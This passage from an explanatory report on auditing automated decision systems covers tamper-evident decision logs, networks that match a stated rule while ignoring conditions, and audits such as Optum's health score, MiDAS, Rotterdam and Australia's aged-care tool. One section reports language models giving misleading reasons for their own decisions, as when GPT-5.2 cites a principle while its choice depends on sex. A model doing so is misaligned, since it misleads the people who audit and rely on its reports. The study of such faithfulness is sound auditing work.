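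With a cryptographic commitment, the operator can keep the data and still prove later that it has not changed them. The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. For each entry $x_i$, the software picks a random number $r_i$ and calculates

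$$c_i = H(r_i, x_i), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $c_i$ is the fingerprint of the entry and $h_i$ links it to all the earlier ones. The operator publishes the latest $h_i$ every day. If it later alters, removes or inserts an entry, the recomputed chain no longer matches the published values. If the municipality had done this, it could not have made the refusal in case 5 look lawful by secretly changing the need score from 7 to 4 after a complaint.

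The random number $r_i$ protects the applicants' privacy. With ten possible need scores, 100 possible incomes, two districts and two outcomes, there are only 4,000 possible entries, so without $r_i$ anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible entry and see which one matched. It also makes deletion possible. When the retention period ends, the operator erases $x_i$ and $r_i$ but keeps $c_i$, so the chain can still be checked but nobody can recover the personal data.

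A commitment proves that an entry hasn't changed since the operator published its fingerprint, but the entry may have been false from the start. False entries are harder to make if the decision letter includes the entry, its random number and its fingerprint. The applicant can then check that the operator committed to the same facts and outcome it gave her, and an auditor can check that the fingerprint is in the chain. The operator can also publish a fingerprint of each software version before using it, so that it can't give the auditor a different version for the replay. The operator could then cheat only with a substitute that reproduces every replayed outcome, and the cryptographic proofs that Rieke and colleagues describe would rule that out too.

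## When a learned system matches its stated rules without following them

An auditor can have a complete and genuine record and still misjudge the system that produced it. If a learned system's outcomes match the stated rule in 99 per cent of cases, she may conclude that it has learned the rule. A 1993 experiment shows why she could be wrong.

*Neural Networks and Open Texture* (Bench-Capon, 1993) introduced the fictional hospital-visit benefit that van Woerkom and colleagues later used to test their consistency check. Its six conditions concern age (with a limit five years lower for women than for men), contributions, marriage to the patient, presence in the UK, capital and distance from the hospital. Because Bench-Capon wrote the rule himself, he could check how much of it a system had learned.

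He trained three neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by numerical weights, with one, two and three intermediate layers. Each learned from 2,400 artificial cases with 64 features, 52 of them irrelevant. On 2,000 new cases, the networks agreed with the rule 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of the time, respectively.

Bench-Capon then made up applicants who met the five other conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two intermediate layers granted the benefit at almost any age, to men and women alike. The third network's decisions depended somewhat on age, but it granted the benefit from far too young an age, with a gap of 15 years between the sexes instead of 5. None of the three networks responded to distance.

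The training data had allowed this. Half of the cases were eligible. The other half consisted of 200 cases designed to fail each condition, with the remaining features filled in at random. An applicant designed to be too young would therefore usually fail some other condition as well, and a network could refuse her for that reason without considering her age. Bench-Capon estimated the effect by assuming that a random applicant fails any given condition half the time. By his arithmetic, a network that knows $k$ of the six conditions wrongly grants

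$$\frac{200\,(6-k)}{2^{k}}$$

of the 1,200 ineligible cases.

| Conditions the network knows | Ineligible cases wrongly granted | Agreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |

A network can reach about the same level of agreement as these networks did by applying only four of the six conditions. When Bench-Capon tested them on cases in which every ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. If half of those cases were eligible, as in the training data, a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would have scored 83 per cent. The networks scored lower than that, so they had probably not fully learned those four conditions either.

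He also retrained the networks on single-failure cases of this kind. The largest never scored much above 80 per cent. The other two now scored about 98 per cent on single-failure cases and reproduced the five-year gap between women and men, although they set both ages 15 years too low. On the original test they scored 99.25 and 99.00 per cent, almost the same as before, so that test could not distinguish a network that ignored two conditions from one that roughly applied all six.

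Real records could resemble either kind of training data. Bench-Capon suggested that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so refused claimants may often fail only one or two conditions. He added that this assumes claimants understand the conditions. An auditor who has the stated rule can check by counting how many conditions each refused claimant failed.

### Test cases for each condition

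Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2022). The auditor first measures how well the system agrees with the rule on ordinary cases. If the agreement is high, she builds a separate test set for each condition she wants to check. Every applicant in each set meets all the other conditions, while the features in the tested condition vary across their full range. A system can score well only if it has learned that condition. Programmers similarly use unit tests to check one component at a time.

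The researchers generated new data and trained new networks 50 times. These are the average accuracies for the networks with one intermediate layer.

| Training data | Ordinary cases | Single-failure cases | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
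| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half of the applicants in the distance test were eligible, so a network that ignored distance would score 50 per cent. On the age test, a network could have scored 57.5 per cent by refusing everyone.

With twenty times as much ordinary data, the networks made very few mistakes on ordinary cases but still did badly on the two special tests. This is because, given the ranges of values in the data, an applicant with random values meets all four conditions on contributions, marriage, presence and capital only about 1.4 per cent of the time. A network that applied those four and ignored age and distance would therefore agree with the rule in 99.8 per cent of ordinary cases. Training rewards agreement with the rule, and learning the other two conditions would barely increase that agreement.

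The networks could learn the conditions on age and distance. When Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to these two conditions and removed the irrelevant features, networks trained on ordinary cases scored at least 97 per cent on every test. In the full problem, the other conditions had hidden these two.

In his bachelor's thesis, *Responsible AI*, Rijsbosch tested all six conditions separately. Networks trained on ordinary cases scored only 84 to 89 per cent even on the simple yes-or-no conditions of marriage and presence in the UK. He then tried the usual remedies and tested the networks on single-failure cases. Larger networks scored at most about 80 per cent, networks trained without the irrelevant features about 85, and networks trained on a larger number of ordinary cases about 90.

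The same problem appeared with a real law. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, a shorter paper with the same main title, used the Dutch rules on who must pay for damage. Networks trained on 500 cases agreed with the law on 98 to 99 per cent of ordinary test cases. One requirement is that the act can be attributed to the person. In the test set for this requirement, 16 of the 128 cases did not meet it. The networks scored 91 to 94 per cent on this set, but a network that answered "must pay" every time would score 87.5 per cent. According to the paper, the largest network wrongly attributed the act in 87.5 per cent of the 16 cases. The network's published accuracy implies that it did so in about two thirds of them, which is still poor.

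Training on single-failure cases improves a system, but a developer must already know the rule to generate them, and could then program it directly. The test sets are more widely useful because an auditor can apply them to a learned system regardless of why the operator chose it. Even if the law is partly vague, she can write tests for the clear conditions.

### What SHAP and LIME revealed

An explanation method may not expose the missing conditions to an auditor who can't write such tests. Bench-Capon tried an early version of such a method by training a network in reverse, from the outcome to the features. Marriage ranked as the most important feature, but two irrelevant features ranked above sex, and distance did not stand out because a long distance helps some applicants and harms others.

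In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and another common method, LIME, to their networks. LIME makes many altered copies of one case, runs the system on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. For networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP rated distance about as influential as the irrelevant features and left sex and type of patient out of the top 20, so anyone who knew the rule could see that something was missing.

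For networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP gave high scores to distance and type of patient. This explanation looked right, but the networks scored only 64 per cent on the distance test. They used both features, but not in the way the rule requires. LIME's explanations did not contradict SHAP's in any of the 120 cases the researchers examined.

Rijsbosch found a similar result with a rule modelled on the Dutch childcare benefit. His best network agreed with the rule in 98.6 per cent of ordinary cases, but it scored only 63 per cent on the test for nationality and residence permits and 69 per cent on the test for hours and price of care. SHAP scores showed that the network used every relevant feature. These scores measure how much a feature changes the output, and a feature can change it a great deal even if the network has learned the wrong threshold or the wrong combination of features.

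### How rare a decisive case can be

These experiments are instances of a general argument. A condition decides a case if the applicant fails it but meets all the others, so that it is the only reason for the refusal. Suppose a condition decides a share $p$ of the recorded cases. A system that ignores it but otherwise follows the rule will agree with the rule on the remaining $1-p$. An auditor who checks $n$ random cases will meet at least one that exposes the gap with probability

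$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a 95 per cent chance she needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, that is 299 cases. If it is 0.1 per cent, she needs 2,995.

In the Dutch damage data, only 16 of the 912 combinations without a duty to pay depend on attribution alone. Half of the ordinary test cases had no duty to pay, so the attribution requirement determined the outcome in about 0.9 per cent of them. A network that had not learned the requirement could still classify 99.1 per cent of the cases correctly.

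An error can do harm even when $p$ is small. If an office decides 10,000 applications a year and $p$ is 1 per cent, it wrongs 100 people a year in the same way. An auditor who finds one of these cases may mistake it for a clerical slip, so she should check whether the mismatches share a condition. The value of $p$ also applies only to one group of applicants at one time. If different people start to apply, a condition that rarely mattered may begin to decide many cases.

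In the municipality's record, the income limit has a $p$ of zero because the only applicants who earned too much, in cases 7 and 8, also had too little need. The software from the replay example ignores income and grants northern applications with a need score of at least 5 and southern ones with a score of at least 8. Its outcomes still match the stated rule in seven of eight cases, and the one mismatch, case 5, is due to district. Without that case, the agreement would have been 100 per cent, even though the software omits one of the two stated conditions and adds district as a criterion.

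Combining every recorded need score with every recorded income in both districts gives 128 possible applicants. The software departs from the rule for 32 of them. It refuses 18 southern applicants who are entitled to the subsidy and grants it to 14 people who earn too much. Some of these combinations may be rare, but the 75 per cent agreement with the rule shows how little the eight recorded cases tested.

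Test cases for each condition find both faults in six runs.

| Condition tested | Held constant | Changed | Stated rule | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income limit | need 9, South | income 15, then 16 | granted, refused | granted, granted |
| need, in the North | income 10 | need 4, then 5 | refused, granted | refused, granted |
| need, in the South | income 10 | need 4, then 5 | refused, granted | refused, refused |

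If the auditor had tested need only in the North, she would have missed the second fault. Tests built from the stated rule can show that a condition is missing, but she has to repeat them across groups to find an unstated criterion.

### Readable substitutes

Some auditors instead fit a simple model, such as a short list of rules, to past decisions and read the system's logic from it. Such a model can match every past decision and still be wrong about how the system decides. For example, all eight of the municipality's decisions fit a model in which the software grants northern applications when need is at least 5 and southern ones when income is at most 10. This model suggests that the applicant in case 5, whose income was 11, would have received the subsidy if she had earned slightly less, but the software would have refused her at any income.

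More careful fitting can't solve this problem, because the record contains no case where the two descriptions give different outcomes. As the ranges of influence across equally good models showed, several descriptions usually fit the same record. A substitute model also reproduces whatever else shaped the outcomes, including corrections by officials, which then looks like part of the system's logic.

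Defenders of substitutes can reply that nobody needs the system's inner logic, only correct predictions about the cases that matter. For a set $S$ of such cases, a system $f$ and a substitute $g$, the relevant measure is

$$\text{agreement}_S(g) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\mathbb{1}\big[g(x)=f(x)\big]$$

By this standard, the substitute above is perfect for northern applicants. It correctly shows that the applicant in case 4, who had a need score of 3, would have needed a 5. It gives the same result as the software for only 40 of the 64 southern combinations of need and income, or 62.5 per cent.

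The reply is sound, but the auditor can calculate that southern figure only by running the software on cases outside the record. On the recorded cases, the substitute matches the software 100 per cent of the time in both districts. She should therefore test a substitute by replay, on cases near the one she wants to explain, and report the agreement there instead of an overall average. Even high agreement doesn't establish which criteria the system uses. A substitute that uses postal codes may predict the system's decisions as well as one that uses ethnicity, and in a discrimination case it matters a great deal which of the two the system uses.

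### Reasons that a language model gives for its own decisions

An operator may also ask a language model to decide a case and explain its decision. The explanation is another readable account of a complicated system, and an auditor can test it by changing the case.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a test from a 2023 paper by Atanasova and colleagues that inserts a random adjective into the input. Suppose a model grants a subsidy to "an applicant" but refuses it to "a widowed applicant" with the same details. If its explanation for the refusal mentions only income, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful because it omits the word that changed the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the test provides no information about the explanation.

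Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that random insertions produce text unlike real cases. They used pairs of real profiles that differed in at most two features, such as two patients or two employees. A second model saw the first model's answer for one profile and predicted its answer for the other, once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

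$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An explanation that raises correct predictions from 70 to 80 per cent removes a third of the errors, so it scores one third.

The test covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs. The scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decided. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of itself includes information that an observer's plausible explanation would lack.

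But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models mispredicted the decision in the other case after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men. An auditor who had read only the first explanation would not have suspected that sex affected the decision.

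When the models predicted income, changes in education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Misleading explanations were therefore not concentrated on sensitive features in general. Mayne and colleagues report that, in 2025, Siegel and colleagues found that larger models gave better explanations and Matton and colleagues found the opposite. In Mayne and colleagues' own data, explanations improved steadily with size in one family of open models and tended to improve in another, but commercial models showed no clear trend.

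These scores measure whether an explanation helps someone predict a decision, not whether the stated reason influenced it. For reasoning to count as faithful, *RFEval* (2026) therefore requires that the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion throughout, and that the reasoning influence the answer. A coherent argument written after the answer was already determined would meet only the first requirement.

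Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether the reasons models give influence their choices. He gave small open models short profiles of several people or films, and asked them to choose one and to name what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. He then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. For comparison, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and both sentences to a profile the model had not mentioned. An auditor could run the same test on an applicant whom a model refused for lack of proof of income.

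With three models and four candidates per question, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. This difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the first three had six candidates to choose from. The most robust finding was that the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than to the one the model had not mentioned. So even when a decision changes after an edit, the new information may not be the cause. In a pilot study, nearly a third of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing.

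Rastogi also repeated all 1,264 questions unchanged, with the models set to pick the most probable next word each time, and every choice stayed the same. Many services instead choose at random among likely words, so their answers can vary between runs. An auditor should therefore use the operator's settings and repeat each case several times before attributing a change to an edit. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the stated reason is true, since a model can repeat the same false reason every time.

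Measurement errors can also distort such tests. Rastogi's first program for reading the answers sometimes recorded a model's choice as the candidate it had just rejected. This happened in 17 per cent of the responses he could check, and would have led him to report six significant results instead of four.

### What the law requires of an explanation

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to solely automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company that only calculates a score may also have to provide this information, even if it leaves the decision to its client. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the client draws strongly on it.

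The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered what the information must contain in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* reports that a court had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure and principles it had "actually applied" to her data, but it gave only limited explanations.

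The court ruled in her favour. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), states that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that, under the ruling, people must be able to learn which of their data the company used. If the company believes that the information includes a trade secret, it must turn to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. The judgment does not require the company to hand over its algorithm. It suggests that it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which an operator can find out by replay.

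An explanation of what the system actually applied has to do more than fit the outcome. If the municipality explained the refusal in case 5 by quoting its stated rule, the explanation would be false, because the applicant meets both conditions. A list of the three inputs would be true but would not help her challenge the refusal. She could challenge it if the municipality told her that the software would have granted the same application from the North.

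US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules in Regulation B, publishes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) states that lenders with complex models may not rely on that checklist when it does not accurately describe why they refused someone.

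The CFPB has since changed many of its other policies. It reports that it withdrew a number of rules and guidance documents in 2025. In April 2026 it issued a final rule that has applied since 21 July. According to the CFPB's summary (2026), the rule amends the provisions on disparate impact (policies that disadvantage a group without singling it out), on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the US consumer law organisation NCLC, argues that the rule severely weakens the enforcement of fair lending law.

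The summary does not list the duty to give reasons among the changes. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that on 5 May 2026 the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03, under which lenders that use machine learning remain fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons.

A lender that takes its reasons from a substitute model or a SHAP ranking could easily send a notice that gives false reasons. It can check a reason by rerunning the application with only that feature improved and seeing whether the refusal becomes an approval. But this check can reject a true reason when an applicant fails more than one requirement. Under the municipality's stated rule, the applicant in case 8 had too little need and too much income, so correcting either one alone would still leave her with a refusal. A lender therefore has to make the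 other features meet the requirements before it tests each reason, as Steging and colleagues did with their test cases.

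## What audits of systems in use have found

Auditors of systems in use can rarely choose their method, because it depends mostly on what the operator discloses. The best-known audits therefore differ in what they could detect as well as in their results.

### A health-risk score trained on the wrong target

US hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Without running the software, they studied a large teaching hospital's records for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The records included the insurance data the software used, the risk scores it produced, and the patients' later illnesses and costs.

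"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (2019) compared Black and white patients to whom a hospital's software had given equal risk scores. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for a programme of extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The software did not use race as an input. Its maker had trained it to predict medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they have worse access to care, so the software gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients.

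To measure the effect, the researchers used a procedure close to a search for a fortiori conflicts. They looked for a white patient above the cut-off and a sicker Black patient below it, swapped the two, and repeated this until no such pairs remained. Black patients' share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. If the number of chronic conditions is the only feature that counts, each swap corresponds to a contradictory pair. Ranking patients by that number is crude, since one grave illness can require more care than three mild ones. The researchers published the change in the group's share but not the pairs.

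The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. A list of influential inputs could not have revealed this problem, because the fault was in the target rather than in any input.

The maker, which news outlets identified as Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Few audits have led to such a direct repair, and this one depended on the company's cooperation.

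### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. People had written its rules, and one rule could get a claimant's weekly earnings wrong. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, this method would assign her $500 for every week, and she would seem to have hidden $500 in each week of her claim.

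The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer, the system could rule that they had committed fraud without staff involvement. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

While facing a federal lawsuit, the agency reviewed its past findings. Its staff could reopen each file and compare the finding with the evidence, so it didn't need statistics. MiDAS had made 22,427 findings on its own, and 20,965 of them (93 per cent) were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 31,206 findings, of which 44 per cent were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between the two error rates doesn't measure how much they helped.

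A consistency check on the decision record would probably have missed the errors in MiDAS. The system applied the same faulty arithmetic to everyone, so people with similar entries got similar results. The mistake became visible only when someone compared the entries with people's actual weekly earnings, which were not in the record.

Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed the people accused to sue for damages under the state constitution, and Michigan agreed to settle for $20 million. Australia made a similar error in the 2010s with its Robodebt scheme, which spread people's annual income evenly over fortnights and demanded repayment of debts they didn't owe.

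### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning system to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and officials investigated people with high scores. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, is unusual because the journalists had the model itself. They had asked several cities for the code behind such systems, and Rotterdam agreed to share its own.

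The model combined 500 decision trees and took 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills, relationships and caseworkers' subjective comments. The consultancy Accenture had built an early version. The training data described 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. Nobody can read the logic of 500 trees directly, so the journalists ran profiles through the model, such as that of a single mother who had recently arrived in the country, and changed characteristics one at a time and in combination.

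Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch each raised the score. In a decision tree, one answer determines which question comes next, so the same characteristic can affect one person's score a great deal and another's hardly at all.

Replay showed that a person's sex itself affected the model's predictions. It could not show whether women in Rotterdam broke the rules more often than men. The training data were poor evidence on that question because they covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for the journalists, compared the model's predictions to random guessing.

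The city had already stopped using the model in 2021, so the replay did not change any investigation of a welfare recipient. The city's own court of audit had warned that year that inputs such as language could produce biased results and that the people affected had little insight into how the city selected them.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

Students in the Netherlands get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. The profile, which officials had written by hand, gave more points to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. Inspectors then visited some of the high scorers at home.

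In 2023 journalists reported that almost all the accused students a group of lawyers had represented came from families with a migration background. These cases can't establish discrimination, because students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those accused. The education minister suspended the profile and commissioned an investigation. The accountancy firm PwC concluded in 2024 that the checks had discriminated indirectly.

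The foundation Algorithm Audit worked with DUO's records, which held no information on migration background. Statistics Netherlands supplied that information as totals for each group, so the auditors never saw any individual's origin. They confirmed that DUO had given students with a non-European background high risk scores, and selected them for checks, more often than students of Dutch origin.

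*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an auditor could have found the problem without those totals. The researchers had data on more than 250,000 students. Their software split the students into clusters and searched for those whose treatment differed most from everyone else's. The results pointed to the same disparities. The researchers warn, however, that a program built to search for large differences will find some in random data. An auditor therefore has to test the clusters on records not used in the search.

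The obvious audit methods would not have detected the bias in DUO's profile. Replaying decisions with a different migration background was impossible, because the profile had no such input. A regression that controlled for age, type of education and distance would have found no effect of origin, because the score depended only on those three criteria. PwC found that DUO had no adequate basis for using them, so controlling for them would have been a clear case of included-variable bias.

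The minister apologised in March 2024. That November the government set aside 61 million euros to repay more than 10,000 students. Many of them may have broken the rules, but the government included them because the agency had gathered its evidence through discriminatory selection.

### An operator that audits itself

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning system to flag suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit, and an advance is a loan against a claimant's first payments. The department runs its own fairness analyses. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained one dated February 2024 through a freedom of information request, and the *Guardian* reported on it that December.

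DWP officials had compared how often the model referred people from different groups and how often those referrals were justified. They found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Before releasing the analysis, the department blacked out which groups had done worse. It had not tested for race, sex, religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy. In 2023 the National Audit Office had pointed to one reason: many claimants skip the optional questions about such characteristics.

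The department replied that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, because a member of staff always makes the final decision. That answers complaints about wrong refusals, but claimants can also object to being selected for investigation, since the process can delay money they need for rent or food.

In 2026 the department began testing another learned system, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, promised to consider alternatives if the model performed badly. The department says such reviews have saved £1.7 billion, and that some criteria must stay secret so that fraudsters can't exploit them. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled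 people and claimants from outside the UK. By its figures, only 21 per cent of reviews uncover a payment error.

That percentage is a benchmark for the trial and does not yet measure the model's performance. Suppose the model raised the overall success rate to 30 per cent, with a rate of 40 per cent among claimants under 50 and 20 per cent among older ones. The department would catch more errors per review, but four in five reviews of older claimants would find no error. The overall rate would not show this, so the department should publish the rate for each group. It also needs to review a random sample of claims to find out how many errors the model misses.

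### Australia's aged-care tool

In Australia, the Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much funded help an older person can get at home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the applicant's place in the queue, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. The eight funding levels range from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. A result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an April 2026 commentary in the Hindustan Times.

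Descriptions of the tool conflict. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it a "rules-based algorithm". According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, the health department told the trade press that it knew of no AI in these assessments. In an internal email included in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official writes that the funding algorithm has three layers. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two, which appear to be the person's abilities and how well their current support meets their needs. The third covers "compounding factors" and consists of regression equations, which the Rules omit.

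The funding algorithm is therefore mostly rule-based, with a statistical part on top. The department says it built the algorithm using data from over 22,000 assessments, so it presumably fitted the regression weights to those data. A few regression equations are far simpler than Rotterdam's 500 trees. The official adds that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it is not a black box. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the country's federal agencies, later said that without more transparency it was a "technological black box". The official was referring to how easy the equations are to follow, and the Ombudsman to whether people can see them.

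The commentary also raises a question about the algorithm's target, similar to the one in the American health study. The algorithm relies on experts' estimates of how much support people with particular answers would need. According to the commentary, there is no known public evidence that anyone compared those estimates with the care people later received, or with how well it worked.

The tool's data come from a trial of a prototype between 17 April and 28 July 2023, according to the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) live trial final report* (2024). The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the 22,002 assessments, and its report is among the released documents. Assessors used two incontinence scales and a depression scale with fewer than 3 per cent of participants each, probably because few met the criteria for them. Data on how each of these scores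 relates to need therefore come from at most 660 people. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside existing funding decisions, and it advised running any system that way for a period before letting it determine funding. Its remit did not include whether the system could replace a human decision-maker.

Guidance from May 2025 still let assessors overrule the algorithm's result. The manual that took effect on 1 November 2025 forbade this for continuing home support and allowed exceptions only for short-term programmes and residential care. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had made this decision before its 2024–25 budget. The department argued that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and do not allow a different result. HelloCare (2026) reports that the aged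 care minister, Sam Rae, said the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", because it relies on what assessors enter.

The ban on overruling the tool also removed a source of evidence for auditors. An assessor who overrules the tool must enter a reason in the software, which leaves a record of the disagreement. Under the ban, the record shows agreement whether or not the assessor thought the result was right.

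In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that assessors had no legal power to replace the system's decisions even when they judged them clinically inappropriate. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had also failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules, and the other on having a body audit those decisions. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson as writing that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". Social Mag describes one complaint, about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who had to wait ten to eleven months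 despite her considerable needs.

In its defence, the department cited its 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The report also criticises the supervision of assessment organisations. The department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays the *Guardian*'s account.

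Anderson's audit covered law and administration, and did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. The closest figure to an error rate comes from people who asked for a review. Aged Care Guide reports that officials confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Officials thus changed or set aside 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. That percentage should not be applied to everyone, since people who feel badly treated are the most likely to ask for a review, but it is high enough to justify reviewing a random sample.

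The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, three weeks before the report appeared. Anderson welcomed this but thought it unclear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result. One of his ten recommendations was a law letting officials replace the algorithm's decision with their own. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower route for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee has since asked for immediate changes to the law.

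The same Ombudsman had found the opposite fault in a system for job seekers, where the software left out a discretion that the law required. Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials had to consider whether to cancel a payment when someone missed an obligation. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the software, so it kept cancelling payments automatically. Nobody noticed the error until September 2023, when outside lawyers raised it while advising on something else, and the responsible department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. An auditor would have needed to read the new law to see that every one of those cancellations lacked the required consideration by an official, because the record matched the old rule perfectly.

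### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, since July 2023. The auditor must be independent, and employers must publish a summary and notify candidates. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

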